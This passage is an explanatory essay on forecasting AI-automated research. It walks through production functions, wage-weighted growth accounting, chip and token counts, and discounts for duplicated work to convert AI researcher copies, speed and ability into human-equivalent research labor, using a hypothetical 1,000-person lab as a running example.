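# Converting the speed, number and ability of AI researchers into effective research labor

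## What is being converted, and the example lab

Effective research labor measures how much research a workforce does, in units of human researchers. A mixed team of people and AI systems has an effective research labor of 500 if it contributes as much as 500 human researchers of some reference kind would. Forecasters of AI progress need this measure because AI systems now help build their successors. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) read this as a sign that research inputs are growing faster than they used to. How much faster depends on how much labor the AI systems supply.

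The reason for expressing that labor as one number is mostly practical. Nobody has yet observed how a million automated researchers (AI systems that do the work of human AI researchers or research engineers) affect progress, but there are records of what happened as AI companies hired more people. Cunningham and colleagues therefore combine human researchers, AI researchers and computing power into a single quantity, "R&D effort", so that they can use the history of human inputs to predict the effect of AI inputs. This assumes that an extra unit of effort has the same effect on progress whether a person or a machine supplied it.

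Older forecasting models include the same conversion step. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes how two of them work, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE, from the research group Epoch. Both use the share of research tasks that AI can do and the available computing power to calculate an amount of research input. A growth equation then turns that input into software progress, meaning AI progress from better algorithms, data and methods rather than more computing power. If the figure for research input is ten times too high, everything calculated from it is wrong as well.

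Public statements about future AI usually give a headcount instead. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected the computing clusters of about 2027 to run millions of instances of a powerful model, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Fortune (2026) repeated his image of a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. These figures don't determine the amount of labor. Even if we simply multiply instances by speed, a million instances could equal 10 million people or 100 million, depending on the speed.

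Counting AI systems without adjusting for their speed can also overstate their labor. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) raises the possibility that the first AI systems able to do all of AI research will need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million of them would then do the work of a few thousand experts. At Amodei's top speed, ten million systems would do the work of a billion experts.

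### Number, speed and ability

A workforce of automated researchers can differ from a human one in number of copies, serial speed and research ability. A copy is one running process of an AI model that works alongside others. Serial speed is how much thinking or work one copy does in a given time, relative to a human. Research ability is the quality of a researcher's output when speed and number are held fixed.

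In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland separate speed, number and ability by comparing three imaginary companies. All three have the same total computing power for research and differ only in their staff and how much time the staff have.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
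| Quality of staff | nobody above today's median | the usual mix | all world-class |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI has taken over the research. Its staff think 50 times as fast, so they get 50 years of working time in one calendar year. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. By the same reasoning, they expect AutomatedCorp to go at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of about 20. They describe these estimates as intuitions. Although they find the scenario plausible, their best guess is far below the 2,500-fold increase in labor that AutomatedCorp gets from having 50 times the time and 50 times the people, even without counting its better staff.

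Forecasters can borrow some evidence on the effect of adding copies of an AI researcher, but they have very little on the effect of making the copies faster or more able. Economists have studied what happens when firms take on more workers, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that their estimates don't cover workers who become smarter or think faster.

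A more basic objection is that no single number can represent speed, number and ability together. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that if labor is a single quantity, enough weak researchers always add up to a strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and it is hard to disagree. He instead splits research into tasks. More capable AI can do a larger share of the tasks, more efficient AI does more work per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already do, and neither improvement makes up for a lack of the other.

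The objection matters most when an estimate converts ability into a number of researchers, for instance by counting one brilliant copy as 50 ordinary ones. It matters much less when the copies are about as able as the people they replace, so the example below starts with that case.

### The simplest production function

The pace of research depends on experiment compute as well as labor. Experiment compute is the computing power used to train and test models in research experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Ideas also get harder to find, because each improvement can be discovered only once. Tadepalli lists some easy improvements that researchers have already made, such as removing duplicated text from training data scraped off the web.

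A production function is a formula that takes quantities of inputs and returns an output. The simplest one in use for AI research comes from Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*:

g = L^α × C^(1−α) × S^(−β)

Here g is the pace of software progress, the proportional rate at which AI software improves. L is effective research labor, C is experiment compute, and S is the level software has reached. It is easiest to set all four to 1 today, so that g = 3 means three times today's pace. The pace of software progress equals labor raised to one power, times experiment compute raised to another, times a term that shrinks as software gets better and the remaining ideas get harder to find. The two powers, α and 1−α, add up to one, so doubling both labor and compute doubles the pace at a given level of software.

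The labor exponent, α, is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. When a formula multiplies powers of its inputs, each input's elasticity is its exponent. Davidson and Houlden use α = 0.5, so 1% more labor makes software progress about 0.5% faster. This approximation holds only for small changes. Doubling labor multiplies the pace by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, and doubling the pace takes four times the labor.

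β does the same job for the difficulty of ideas. With Davidson and Houlden's central value of 0.25, software that is twice as good as today's improves at 84% of today's pace unless labor or compute has grown in the meantime. Forethought has a toy version that shows the race between the two effects. One AI system writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, after which the same hardware runs two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, even though the workforce doubles every time. If the second doubling takes only three papers, it is over in a month and a half and progress speeds up.

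This matters for a forecast that runs over years, but less for the conversion itself, which compares two workforces at the same moment with the same software and experiment compute. C and S are then both 1, so the formula reduces to g = L^α.

People disagree about α. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, uses an exponent of 0.55, taken from Greenblatt. In Kwa's (2026) example, researchers who become 2.83 times as productive speed up research and development as a whole by a factor of 1.77. His earlier METR forecast, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), puts labor's share of the combined exponent at only 0.12 to 0.35. Part of the gap is probably because Greenblatt's exponent applies to people working faster, while the lower range applies to more work done in parallel, some of which duplicates other work. Davidson and Houlden's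 figure for extra parallel workers falls to 0.3, within METR's range, once they allow for duplication.

### What the formula assumes about labor and compute

Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas, and it assumes a fixed, moderate degree of substitution between labor and compute. More of one can always make up for less of the other, but at a worsening rate. Kwa illustrates the alternatives with left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without the other, and with butter and margarine, where either will do. A more general formula, called constant elasticity of substitution (CES), covers the whole range. Its substitution parameter is 0 for left and right shoes, 1 for Cobb-Douglas, and above 1 for butter and margarine.

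Nobody knows the right value for AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute as the prices of the two changed. They got 2.58 when they counted raw compute, which would make staff and compute easy to substitute for each other. When they instead counted the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They had 27 data points and, lacking better data, assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. Cobb-Douglas is a convenient assumption that falls between the two results, but the estimates don't establish it.

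If labor and compute are even slightly harder to substitute for each other than Cobb-Douglas assumes, the pace of progress has a ceiling, however much labor is added. Forethought considers a case with a substitution parameter of about 0.83 and equal weights on labor and compute, where the ceiling is around 30 times today's pace. It treats the difference from Cobb-Douglas as minor until labor has grown far more than a thousandfold. That seems to understate the difference, because with 900 times the labor, Cobb-Douglas gives a 30-fold speed-up, while the formula with the ceiling gives about 10-fold.

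### The example lab

The number 900 comes from a scenario by Davidson and Houlden, which is the running example from here on. A lab employs 1,000 human researchers. AI then replaces all of them, with 30 copies for each person. Each copy thinks 30 times as fast as the person it replaced and is equally able, so the workforce's average ability stays the same. Experiment compute doesn't change either.

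The lab used to have 1,000 human researchers. It now has 30,000 AI copies, each of which does 30 days of thinking in a day. With 30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, the naive estimate is 30 × 30 = 900 times the labor, equivalent to 900,000 human researchers.

Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that they picked these figures. "AI that automates AI research" could mean a tenfold increase in labor or a 100,000-fold one, and they wanted a fixed scenario in between. They define it by its effect because real systems would be much better than people at some parts of the job and worse at others. In the scenario, AI affects progress as much as replacing each researcher with 30 equally able ones who work 30 times as fast. Using the same factor for number and speed is convenient because any difference in what they contribute must come from how the conversion treats them.

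The pace of progress does not rise 900-fold. With α = 0.5 the formula already brings 900 down to 30, because experiment compute has stayed put, and Davidson and Houlden's own calculation ends at about 15 after a discount for duplicated work. With Greenblatt's 0.55 in place of 0.5, the undiscounted figure would be 42. None of these results yet allows for mistakes, for the people who have to check the work, or for copies that are better or worse than the staff they replaced. A full estimate takes the following steps, in this order:

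1. Choose the unit, since a lab's researchers are not all alike and "one researcher" could mean several things.
2. Count how many copies the lab's computing power can run.
3. Discount the copies for duplicated and uncoordinated work.
4. Convert serial speed into labor.
5. Put a value on top ability, using data about human researchers.
6. Decide whether greater ability multiplies labor or makes each experiment worth more.
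7. Divide the computing power that runs the AI among more copies, faster copies and larger models.
8. Subtract the cost of errors, checking and human attention.
9. Compare the estimate with the measured effects of today's AI tools.
10. State the result as a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster research goes with AI help than without it.
11. Change the doubtful choices one at a time and see how far the forecast moves.

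## Choosing the unit: how growth accounting weights unlike workers

Anyone estimating effective research labor has to decide what kind of worker counts as one researcher. Suppose the example lab's 1,000 staff are 800 engineers who cost $0.5 million a year each and 200 senior researchers who cost $2 million each. This gap is modest compared with the pay offers some star researchers get. If pay is a fair guide to contribution, one senior is worth four engineers, so the lab has as much labor as 1,600 engineers or 400 seniors. The naive estimate of 900 times the labor is then equivalent to 900,000 average researchers, 1.44 million engineers or 360,000 seniors. These are the same amount of labor in different units, but anyone who takes "360,000 researchers" to mean engineers underestimates it by a factor of four.

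### Weighting hours by pay

Growth accounting splits the growth of an economy's output into a part that comes from more inputs and a remainder called productivity growth. To measure labor input, economists have to add up the hours of unlike workers. A plain total would count a trainee's hour the same as a surgeon's, so they weight each type of worker's hours by pay. This assumes that pay tracks marginal product, the extra output from one more hour of that type of work. The assumption should hold roughly, because an employer keeps hiring until another hour is worth no more than it costs.

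Jorgenson and Griliches (1967), in *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, applied this to the US economy from 1945 to 1965, sorting working men by years of schooling. In 1963 an hour from a man with five or more years of college cost 1.73 times the average, and one from a man with at most four years of elementary school cost 0.41 times the average. Because schooling was rising, weighting the hours raised their estimate of input growth (labor and capital together) from 2.97% to 3.47% a year and lowered their estimate of productivity growth from 0.58% to 0.10% a year. Better-educated labor therefore accounted for most of the productivity growth remaining at that stage of their calculation.

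Later criticism of the paper focused especially on a different step, an adjustment for how heavily firms used their capital and labor, according to Griliches, in *Hedonic Price Indexes and the Measurement of Capital and Productivity*. The weighting by pay has lasted. Gollop and Jorgenson, in *U.S. Productivity Growth by Industry, 1947–73*, built indexes for separate industries on the same assumption about employers' choices, which they call producer equilibrium. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, describes the current official US method. It sorts the workers in each industry into 192 groups by age, sex, education and whether they are self-employed, then combines the groups with a Törnqvist index:

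growth of labor input = sum over types of (average cost share × growth in hours)

In symbols:

ln(L₁/L₀) = Σ ½(s₀ + s₁) × ln(h₁/h₀)

L is labor input, h is the hours of one type of worker, and s is that type's cost share, or its fraction of the total wage bill. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the start and end of the period. Growth is the natural logarithm of the end value divided by the start value, which for small changes is nearly the same as the percentage change.

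The Bureau of Labor Statistics calls the gap between the growth of labor input and the growth of unweighted hours "labor composition." In its *Changes in the Composition of Labor for BLS Multifactor Productivity Measures, 2014* (2016), hours in private business grew 0.8% a year from 1987 to 2014, and composition added 0.4 percentage points a year, a third of the growth in labor input. Hours and composition can move in opposite directions. In 2009 hours fell 7.2% but labor input fell only 6.2%, because younger and less educated workers usually lose their jobs first in a recession.

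If the example lab doubles its seniors to 400 and keeps its 800 engineers, headcount rises 20%. Each group started with $400 million, half the wage bill. If each group still gets half afterwards, the log of labor input rises by 0.5 × ln 2, or about 0.35, so labor input rises 41%.

That answer depends on senior pay falling to $1 million, which keeps the shares equal. Pay might fall that far if the second senior on a project adds less than the first. If pay doesn't change, seniors get two-thirds of the new wage bill, their average share over the period is 58%, and labor input rises by 50%. Measuring labor in engineer equivalents also gives 50%, since the lab goes from the equivalent of 1,600 engineers to 2,400.

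When labor of every type grows by the same factor, the weights make no difference. In the example lab, the copies replace both engineers and seniors, so the naive figure is 900-fold whatever each group earned. The weights matter when AI multiplies some kinds of work more than others.

### Adding compute to the wage bill

Cunningham and colleagues use the same kind of weighting to combine people, experiment compute and inference compute (the computing power that runs AI models, including automated researchers) into one measure of research effort. They derive a condition under which an input's share of spending equals its elasticity. Under that condition, a forecaster could calculate the elasticity from the lab's accounts.

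A lab that wants a given amount of research effort as cheaply as possible will arrange its spending so that the last dollar on each input buys the same amount of effort. If a dollar on chips bought more than a dollar on staff, the lab could get the same effort for less money by shifting spending from staff to chips. The price of each input is therefore proportional to its marginal product, and spending on it is proportional to its marginal product times its quantity.

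The next step assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles research effort. A theorem of Euler's then guarantees that marginal product times quantity, summed over all the inputs, equals total effort. So:

cost share = (marginal product × quantity) / total effort = elasticity

The assumption of constant returns is harmless here, because research effort is an index with no natural scale. A separate term in the model covers whether twice the effort brings twice the progress. Growth in research effort is then an average of the growth rates of the inputs, weighted by spending:

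growth of research effort = (share of people × growth of human labor) + (share of experiments × growth of experiment compute) + (share of inference × growth of inference compute)

Suppose a lab spends 25% of its budget on people, 60% on experiments and 15% on running AI researchers. Doubling only the AI researchers multiplies research effort by 2^0.15, an 11% increase. Effective research labor excludes experiments, so its shares are fractions of the remaining 40% of the budget. AI's share of that is 37.5%, so doubling the AI researchers raises effective labor by 30%. If the lab minimizes its costs, the 40% is also the labor exponent α in the simple production function.

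### What the labs' accounts show

Epoch AI has broken down spending at three companies. Its figures for Anthropic are based on press reports, and those for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai come from the documents they published when they went public in January 2026.

| $ million | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, Jan–Sep 2025 | Z.ai, Jan–Jun 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
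| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Staff as a share of staff plus R&D compute | at most 41% | 25% | 28% |

If the Chinese companies' shares are read as elasticities, α is a little over a quarter, well below Davidson and Houlden's 0.5 and inside METR's range of 0.12 to 0.35. Cunningham and colleagues cite an older estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. None of these shares is exactly right. The staff figures include employees who aren't researchers, which overstates labor's share, while R&D compute includes the final training runs of released models as well as experiments, which understates it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, find that most of this spending goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that the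 companies never release.

The evidence on growth is better. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. To test whether AI progress could become self-sustaining, they assume that research effort has been tripling every year. People and experiment compute both grew at about that rate, so the missing weights have little effect on the combined growth rate.

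Spending shares matter because of inference compute. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much labs spend running AI for their own research. One clue is that the share of OpenAI's research compute going to internal coding rose 100-fold, but a rise that large must have started from less than 1%. Under the Törnqvist formula, the same 100-fold increase adds about 2% to research effort if the inference share of research spending rose from 0.01% to 1%, and about 26% if it rose from 0.1% to 10%.

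Figures for total compute don't fill the gap. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, but that includes the cost of serving customers. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish their spending on inference for research, along with a breakdown of their staff by seniority and between researchers and engineers. With the staff breakdown, a forecaster could apply the calculation from the example of 800 engineers and 200 seniors to a real lab.

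### A copy has no wage

An automated researcher has no wage. The closest substitute is the cost of the chips it runs on, which can be a poor guide to its contribution. Suppose a copy does an engineer's job for $50,000 a year in computing costs, while the engineer costs $500,000. Weighting by cost counts the copy as a tenth of an engineer, although the two do the same work. This gap couldn't last once the market settled, because the lab would keep replacing engineers until their pay fell or none were left. But labs take time to adjust, and a forecast of automated research is mostly about that period, when the cost of copies is likely to understate the labor they supply.

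Jorgenson and Griliches recognized that nobody can observe the prices of new inputs until those inputs reach the market. They suggested estimating marginal products directly from data on inputs and output. For AI, that means measuring how much research the copies get done.

Jorgenson and Griliches also give a test for whether unlike things can share a unit. Fuel, for example, can be measured in tons or in units of heat. Heat is the right unit if the marginal products of different fuels move in proportion when fuel is measured in heat but not when it is measured in tons. By the same test, a forecaster can count one fast AI copy as several slow ones only if the ratio between their contributions stays fixed as the workforce changes. Without evidence of a fixed ratio, Jorgenson and Griliches regard the choice of unit as arbitrary.

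### Prices that fall while spending rises

Compute is quickly getting cheaper, but Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that usage is growing even faster, so total spending keeps rising. A lab whose compute bill triples while the price halves has six times the compute. To convert spending into quantity, a forecaster needs a price index, and Cunningham and colleagues know of no existing one that suits AI research, where compute prices are falling fast but wages are not. Jorgenson and Griliches show that overstating the growth of a price understates the growth of the quantity by the same amount.

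Even with the right prices, the quantity can be measured in more than one way. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their capacity in basic 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. If the lab with 15% of its budget in inference expanded that input at the first rate, its research effort would rise 26% from that input alone, compared with 15% at the second rate.

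### Labs that misjudge, and changes too large for the weights

Cost shares equal elasticities only if labs minimize costs. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the shares are still informative if labs don't, because they reflect a lab's own beliefs about what each input adds. That is reasonable, but beliefs about a technology this new could easily be wrong, and a company whose staff doubles or triples every year has probably not settled on its preferred mix of people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest some checks that don't depend on spending. The most convincing is to give teams random amounts of labor and experiment compute and compare their progress, perhaps using AI labor instead of human labor to keep the cost down. A cheaper check is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

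Even perfectly measured cost shares describe only the effect of small changes. Suppose AI gives the example lab 900 times as much engineering labor, while its 200 seniors stay human and work as before. If engineers and seniors keep equal cost shares, total labor rises by 900^0.5, or 30-fold. If a senior always equals four engineers, it rises about 450-fold. When the lab doubled its seniors, the same two assumptions gave increases of 41% and 50%, a difference most forecasters could accept. Today's wage bill is the same under both assumptions, so it can't be used to choose between the 30-fold and 450-fold estimates.

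Government statisticians avoid this problem by chaining, which means measuring growth one period at a time and updating the weights as pay changes. A forecaster can't do this because the later weights depend on pay that isn't known yet.

### Ideas that others reuse

Pay reflects at most what work is worth to the employer. Jorgenson and Griliches count only private benefits and costs, so their weights leave out an idea's value to everyone else who uses it. A researcher whose training method spreads to every lab may earn no more than one whose equally useful method stays secret. Epoch AI notes that economists of innovation think such spillovers are large, but doubts that they could make up for a tenfold difference in compute between labs. In a forecast of one lab's progress, the omission matters mainly through the ideas the lab picks up from others. In a forecast for the whole field, pay gives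 too little weight to the people who produce the ideas that spread. If those people are mostly seniors, counting one senior as four engineers undervalues seniors.

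## Counting how many AI researchers a compute budget can run

With a unit chosen, the next step is to count the automated researchers. A lab can start as many copies of a model as its chips will run, so the count is a division:

human-speed researchers = (chips × share that runs researchers × tokens per second per chip) / tokens per human-second

Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and in English they average about three-quarters of a word. A human-second is one second of work by the reference researcher, and "tokens per human-second" is the number of tokens the model has to write to do the same work. Suppose a lab with 1 million chips uses 10% of them to run researchers, gets 150 tokens a second from each chip, and has a model that needs 15 tokens per human-second. The lab can run 100,000 × 150 / 15 = 1 million researchers at human speed, or 100,000 at ten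 times human speed.

Greenblatt and Lifland merge the last two terms into one figure, the number of chips per researcher. The automated lab in their comparison of hypothetical companies has 10 million H100s (Nvidia AI chips) and uses a fifth of them, 2 million, to run AI researchers. A researcher at human speed takes a fifth of a chip, so the lab can run 10 million of them. A researcher at 50 times human speed takes ten chips, so the lab can run only 200,000.

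Greenblatt and Lifland got the figure of a fifth of a chip by assuming, not measuring, that the lab could run about one human-speed researcher for every chip it owns. They also point out that a second of human thought may take 10^14 to 10^15 arithmetic operations, which an H100 can do in 0.1 to 1 second. Their figure falls inside that range, but a tenfold range for brains is weak evidence of how much compute a language model needs.

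If the labor of one average researcher takes a fifth of an H100, the example lab needs 180,000 H100s to get the labor of 900,000 average researchers. If those are a fifth of its chips, it owns 900,000 H100s.

### How many tokens a chip produces

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, calculates a chip's output from its memory. To write one token, the chip has to read all the model's parameters from memory, along with a stored record of the context, which is the text that copy of the model is working on. This reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Running many copies at once saves time because the chip can read the parameters once to produce a token for each copy.

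The forecast's example is a hypothetical 2027 chip that has 17.8 terabytes of memory and can read 720 terabytes a second. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes. With a little memory set aside for other purposes, 11 terabytes are left, enough to run 440 copies with an average context of 20,000 tokens. Generating one token for every copy requires reading all 16 terabytes of parameters and context, so each copy generates 45 tokens a second, and the chip generates nearly 20,000 a second in total.

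Longer contexts also reduce output per chip, because fewer copies fit in memory. If the average context grows to 200,000 tokens, as it easily could for an agent that spends days on a large codebase, the same memory holds only 44 copies. Each still generates 45 tokens a second, so output per chip falls by nine-tenths.

The forecast rates this chip as equal to 100 H100s in arithmetic but 200 in memory bandwidth. A forecaster who counts "H100-equivalents" by arithmetic and then applies an H100's token rate would estimate half as many copies as the chip can run. A November 2026 index by Jason Li, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, is more useful here because it compares chips on memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic.

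### How many tokens match a second of work

AI 2027 puts human thinking at about 10 words, or 13 tokens, a second. This is more a convention than a finding, since nobody knows how to count thought in words. People speak at two or three words a second, and a forecaster who used speech as the baseline would get about four times as many researchers from the same chips.

The model may also need more words than a person to reach the same answer. If it has to write out eight times as much reasoning, it needs 104 tokens per human-second, and the budget can run only an eighth as many researchers. Forethought considers a case in which AI needs thousands of seconds of thought for each second of an expert's. The same adjustment would then raise the example lab's requirement from 180,000 chips to hundreds of millions.

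When an agent uses tools, the compute budget has to cover reading as well as writing. Each time the agent runs a test or opens a file, the model has to read the result along with everything before it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists the flagship model, Sol, at $30 per million tokens written and $5 per million read, with a 90% discount for text the system has kept from an earlier call. An agent that makes 100 calls with a context of 100,000 tokens reads 10 million tokens, which costs $50 at full price and about $5 with the discount. If it writes 1,000 tokens per call, the writing costs $3. Epoch AI models reading and writing separately when it estimates how many tokens the world's chips could produce, and estimates of how many agents a budget can run should do the same.

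Forecasters can get a better figure by measuring token use on finished tasks. Suppose a task takes a researcher four hours, or 14,400 seconds, and the model writes 3 million tokens for each such task it completes. That is 208 tokens per human-second, 16 times the figure based on thinking speed. The higher figure already includes long-winded reasoning and failed attempts, so the forecaster shouldn't adjust for those again later.

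### Three published counts

Forethought and the takeoff supplement to AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), make the same kind of calculation from different assumptions.

| | Greenblatt and Lifland | Forethought | Kokotajlo and Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 10 million H100s | enough to train a frontier model | 10 million H100-equivalents |
| Share that runs researchers | 20% | all of it | 5% |
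| Copies | 200,000 | hundreds of thousands in 2025, many millions within a few years | 200,000 |
| Speed of each copy | 50 times human | about 10 words a second | about 400 tokens a second |
| Human-speed researchers | 10 million | same as the number of copies | 6 million by tokens, 1.5 million by tasks |

Forethought bases its estimate on the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy. A rough calculation gives a similar number. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, and generating a token takes about two, so the chips that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens could generate 45 trillion in the same time. If training lasted 100 days, that is about 5 million tokens a second, enough for 400,000 copies at 13 tokens a second each. Chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training, so the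 real number would be lower. The number of copies rises over time because larger models train on more text.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure of 400 tokens a second is about 30 times human thinking speed, so 200,000 copies would equal 6 million people. They count these copies as only 50,000 agents, or one for every four copies, that finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best humans. That makes the workforce equal to 1.5 million people. This reduction is sensible because a copy that writes 30 times as fast as a person thinks won't necessarily finish its work 30 times as fast.

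The two identical counts of 200,000 are not fully independent, so their agreement is weak evidence. Lifland worked on both, and Greenblatt and Lifland's numbers for copies and speed are basically those of AI 2027, although they report getting similar ones from their own estimate. Their 50-fold speed also includes a factor of three for working around the clock. The estimate of 6 million doesn't, so in eight-hour workdays it would be 18 million. All three estimates imply that a leading lab could run far more researchers than it employs, but they leave the number uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

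### How the count changes over time

The cost of running a copy of fixed ability is falling quickly, though estimates of the rate differ a lot. Tadepalli starts from an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that the computing power needed to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, falls about 3.2-fold a year. They infer this from the prices of models that anyone can download, after removing the effect of better hardware. Because the estimate rests on a few models over a short period, Tadepalli pools it with three estimates of training efficiency and gets 2.5-fold a year. Forethought cites an informal analysis in which the cost fell about tenfold a year, but that figure includes the effects of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Forethought itself uses a halving every six months, or fourfold a year.

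The gap between the two estimates grows with time. After two years on the same 180,000 chips, the example lab's 900,000 human-speed researchers become 5.7 million at Tadepalli's pooled rate and about 90 million at the tenfold rate. The lower figure is safer here because falling prices already include gains from better hardware, so a forecaster who uses them and also adds better chips to the budget counts those gains twice. But none of these rates comes from research work, and the cost of running a week-long project may not fall by the same factor as the cost of answering science questions. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress becomes self-sustaining.

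Labs can use the savings to run more copies or a more capable model. According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), the mid-range model Terra performs as well as the earlier GPT‑5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price. A lab with the same budget can run twice as many copies at GPT‑5.5's level, or move to the more capable Sol and run fewer. Forethought observes that developers tend to choose the most powerful model they have. In that case, the number of copies of a lab's best model will grow more slowly than the fixed-ability rates suggest.

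The share of compute that runs AI researchers has recently changed even faster. The 100-fold rise at OpenAI in the six months to July 2026 means the share going to internal coding doubled about every four weeks. Internal use of agents, measured in tokens, rose only about 22-fold. The figures may differ because they cover different groups of staff, since OpenAI mentions teams such as sales and finance alongside research, or because researchers moved to models that need more compute per token. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds a similar doubling time for researchers' use, valued at public prices.

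This growth can't go on for long. A share of 1% that doubles every month reaches 64% after six months, and the count can't double again without more chips or copies that need less compute. OpenAI gave no absolute share, so a forecaster can't use its figure to judge whether 5% or 20% is closer to the truth.

### Where counts go wrong

The formula counts copies of a model even if the model can't do the job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that people stepped in at least once on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by November agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex inference coding tasks. Running more copies of the same model doesn't close these gaps. In Tadepalli's model, with his central value for how well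 one research task can substitute for another, unlimited copies that can do half of the tasks raise research capacity at most sixfold, because people still have to do the other half.

Counting the same chips twice is an easier mistake to fix. Greenblatt and Lifland credit their automated company with all 10 million chips for its research, although a fifth of them run the researchers. If the example lab takes the 180,000 chips that run its AI researchers from the 900,000 it used for experiments, experiment compute falls by a fifth. With α = 0.5, the undiscounted speed-up drops from 30 to about 27. The loss is larger in Forethought's calculation, where running the full number of copies uses all the computing power counted and leaves none of it to train the next model.

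Token counts aren't a good measure of labor either. At 13 tokens a second, a person's thinking in an eight-hour day comes to about 370,000 tokens, which would cost $11 to generate at Sol's price. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day. That would buy 20 million output tokens, equivalent to a day's thinking by more than 50 people. Yet agents across the research organization ran for only 3.1 eight-hour days per human workday, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person. Much of the $600 probably pays for input tokens. Running time is a better guide than tokens, but it still overstates labor if several agents share a job, as in GPT‑5.6's "ultra" setting, which puts four agents on a task by default.

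Finally, researchers spend time waiting for experiments. Suppose someone takes four hours to write an experiment and then waits four hours for the result. A copy at 30 times human speed writes it in eight minutes but still waits four hours, so it is busy 3% of the time. If all 30,000 copies in the example lab worked this way, fewer than 1,000 would be thinking at any moment. The lab could give each copy more projects, but those need experiments too, and experiment compute hasn't grown. AI 2027 keeps the share of compute for automated researchers at 6% throughout 2027 because a larger share would take chips away from experiments, which are already short of compute, to add labor the lab has plenty of.

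## Discounting parallel copies for duplicated and uncoordinated work

The example lab now runs 30 copies for every researcher it used to employ, but they don't supply 30 times as much effective labor. A factory that doubles its staff and machines can at least double its output by doing everything twice. The economist Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that the same isn't guaranteed in research. If two teams make the same discovery, the lab gains almost nothing from the second one.

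Avoiding duplication takes time, because researchers have to tell one another what they are doing. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Brooks's law, from Fred Brooks's 1975 book on software projects, under which communication grows with the square of the number of people. The lab's 1,000 human researchers formed about 500,000 pairs who might need to talk, while its 30,000 copies form about 450 million. Since no organization can have everyone talk to everyone, information usually passes through layers of managers and summaries, and some of it is lost.

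Some steps also have to wait for earlier ones. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the speed-up from N workers when a fraction p of the work can run in parallel:

speed-up = 1 / ((1−p) + p/N)

If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, 30 workers finish it 7.7 times as fast as one worker, and no number of workers can finish it more than ten times as fast. A lab can partly avoid this limit by running many projects at once. *The Novelty Bottleneck* connects this with Gustafson's law, under which extra workers can solve more problems in the same time even if they can't finish any one problem much sooner. Running projects in parallel helps only if they don't need each other's results.

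### The parallelization exponent

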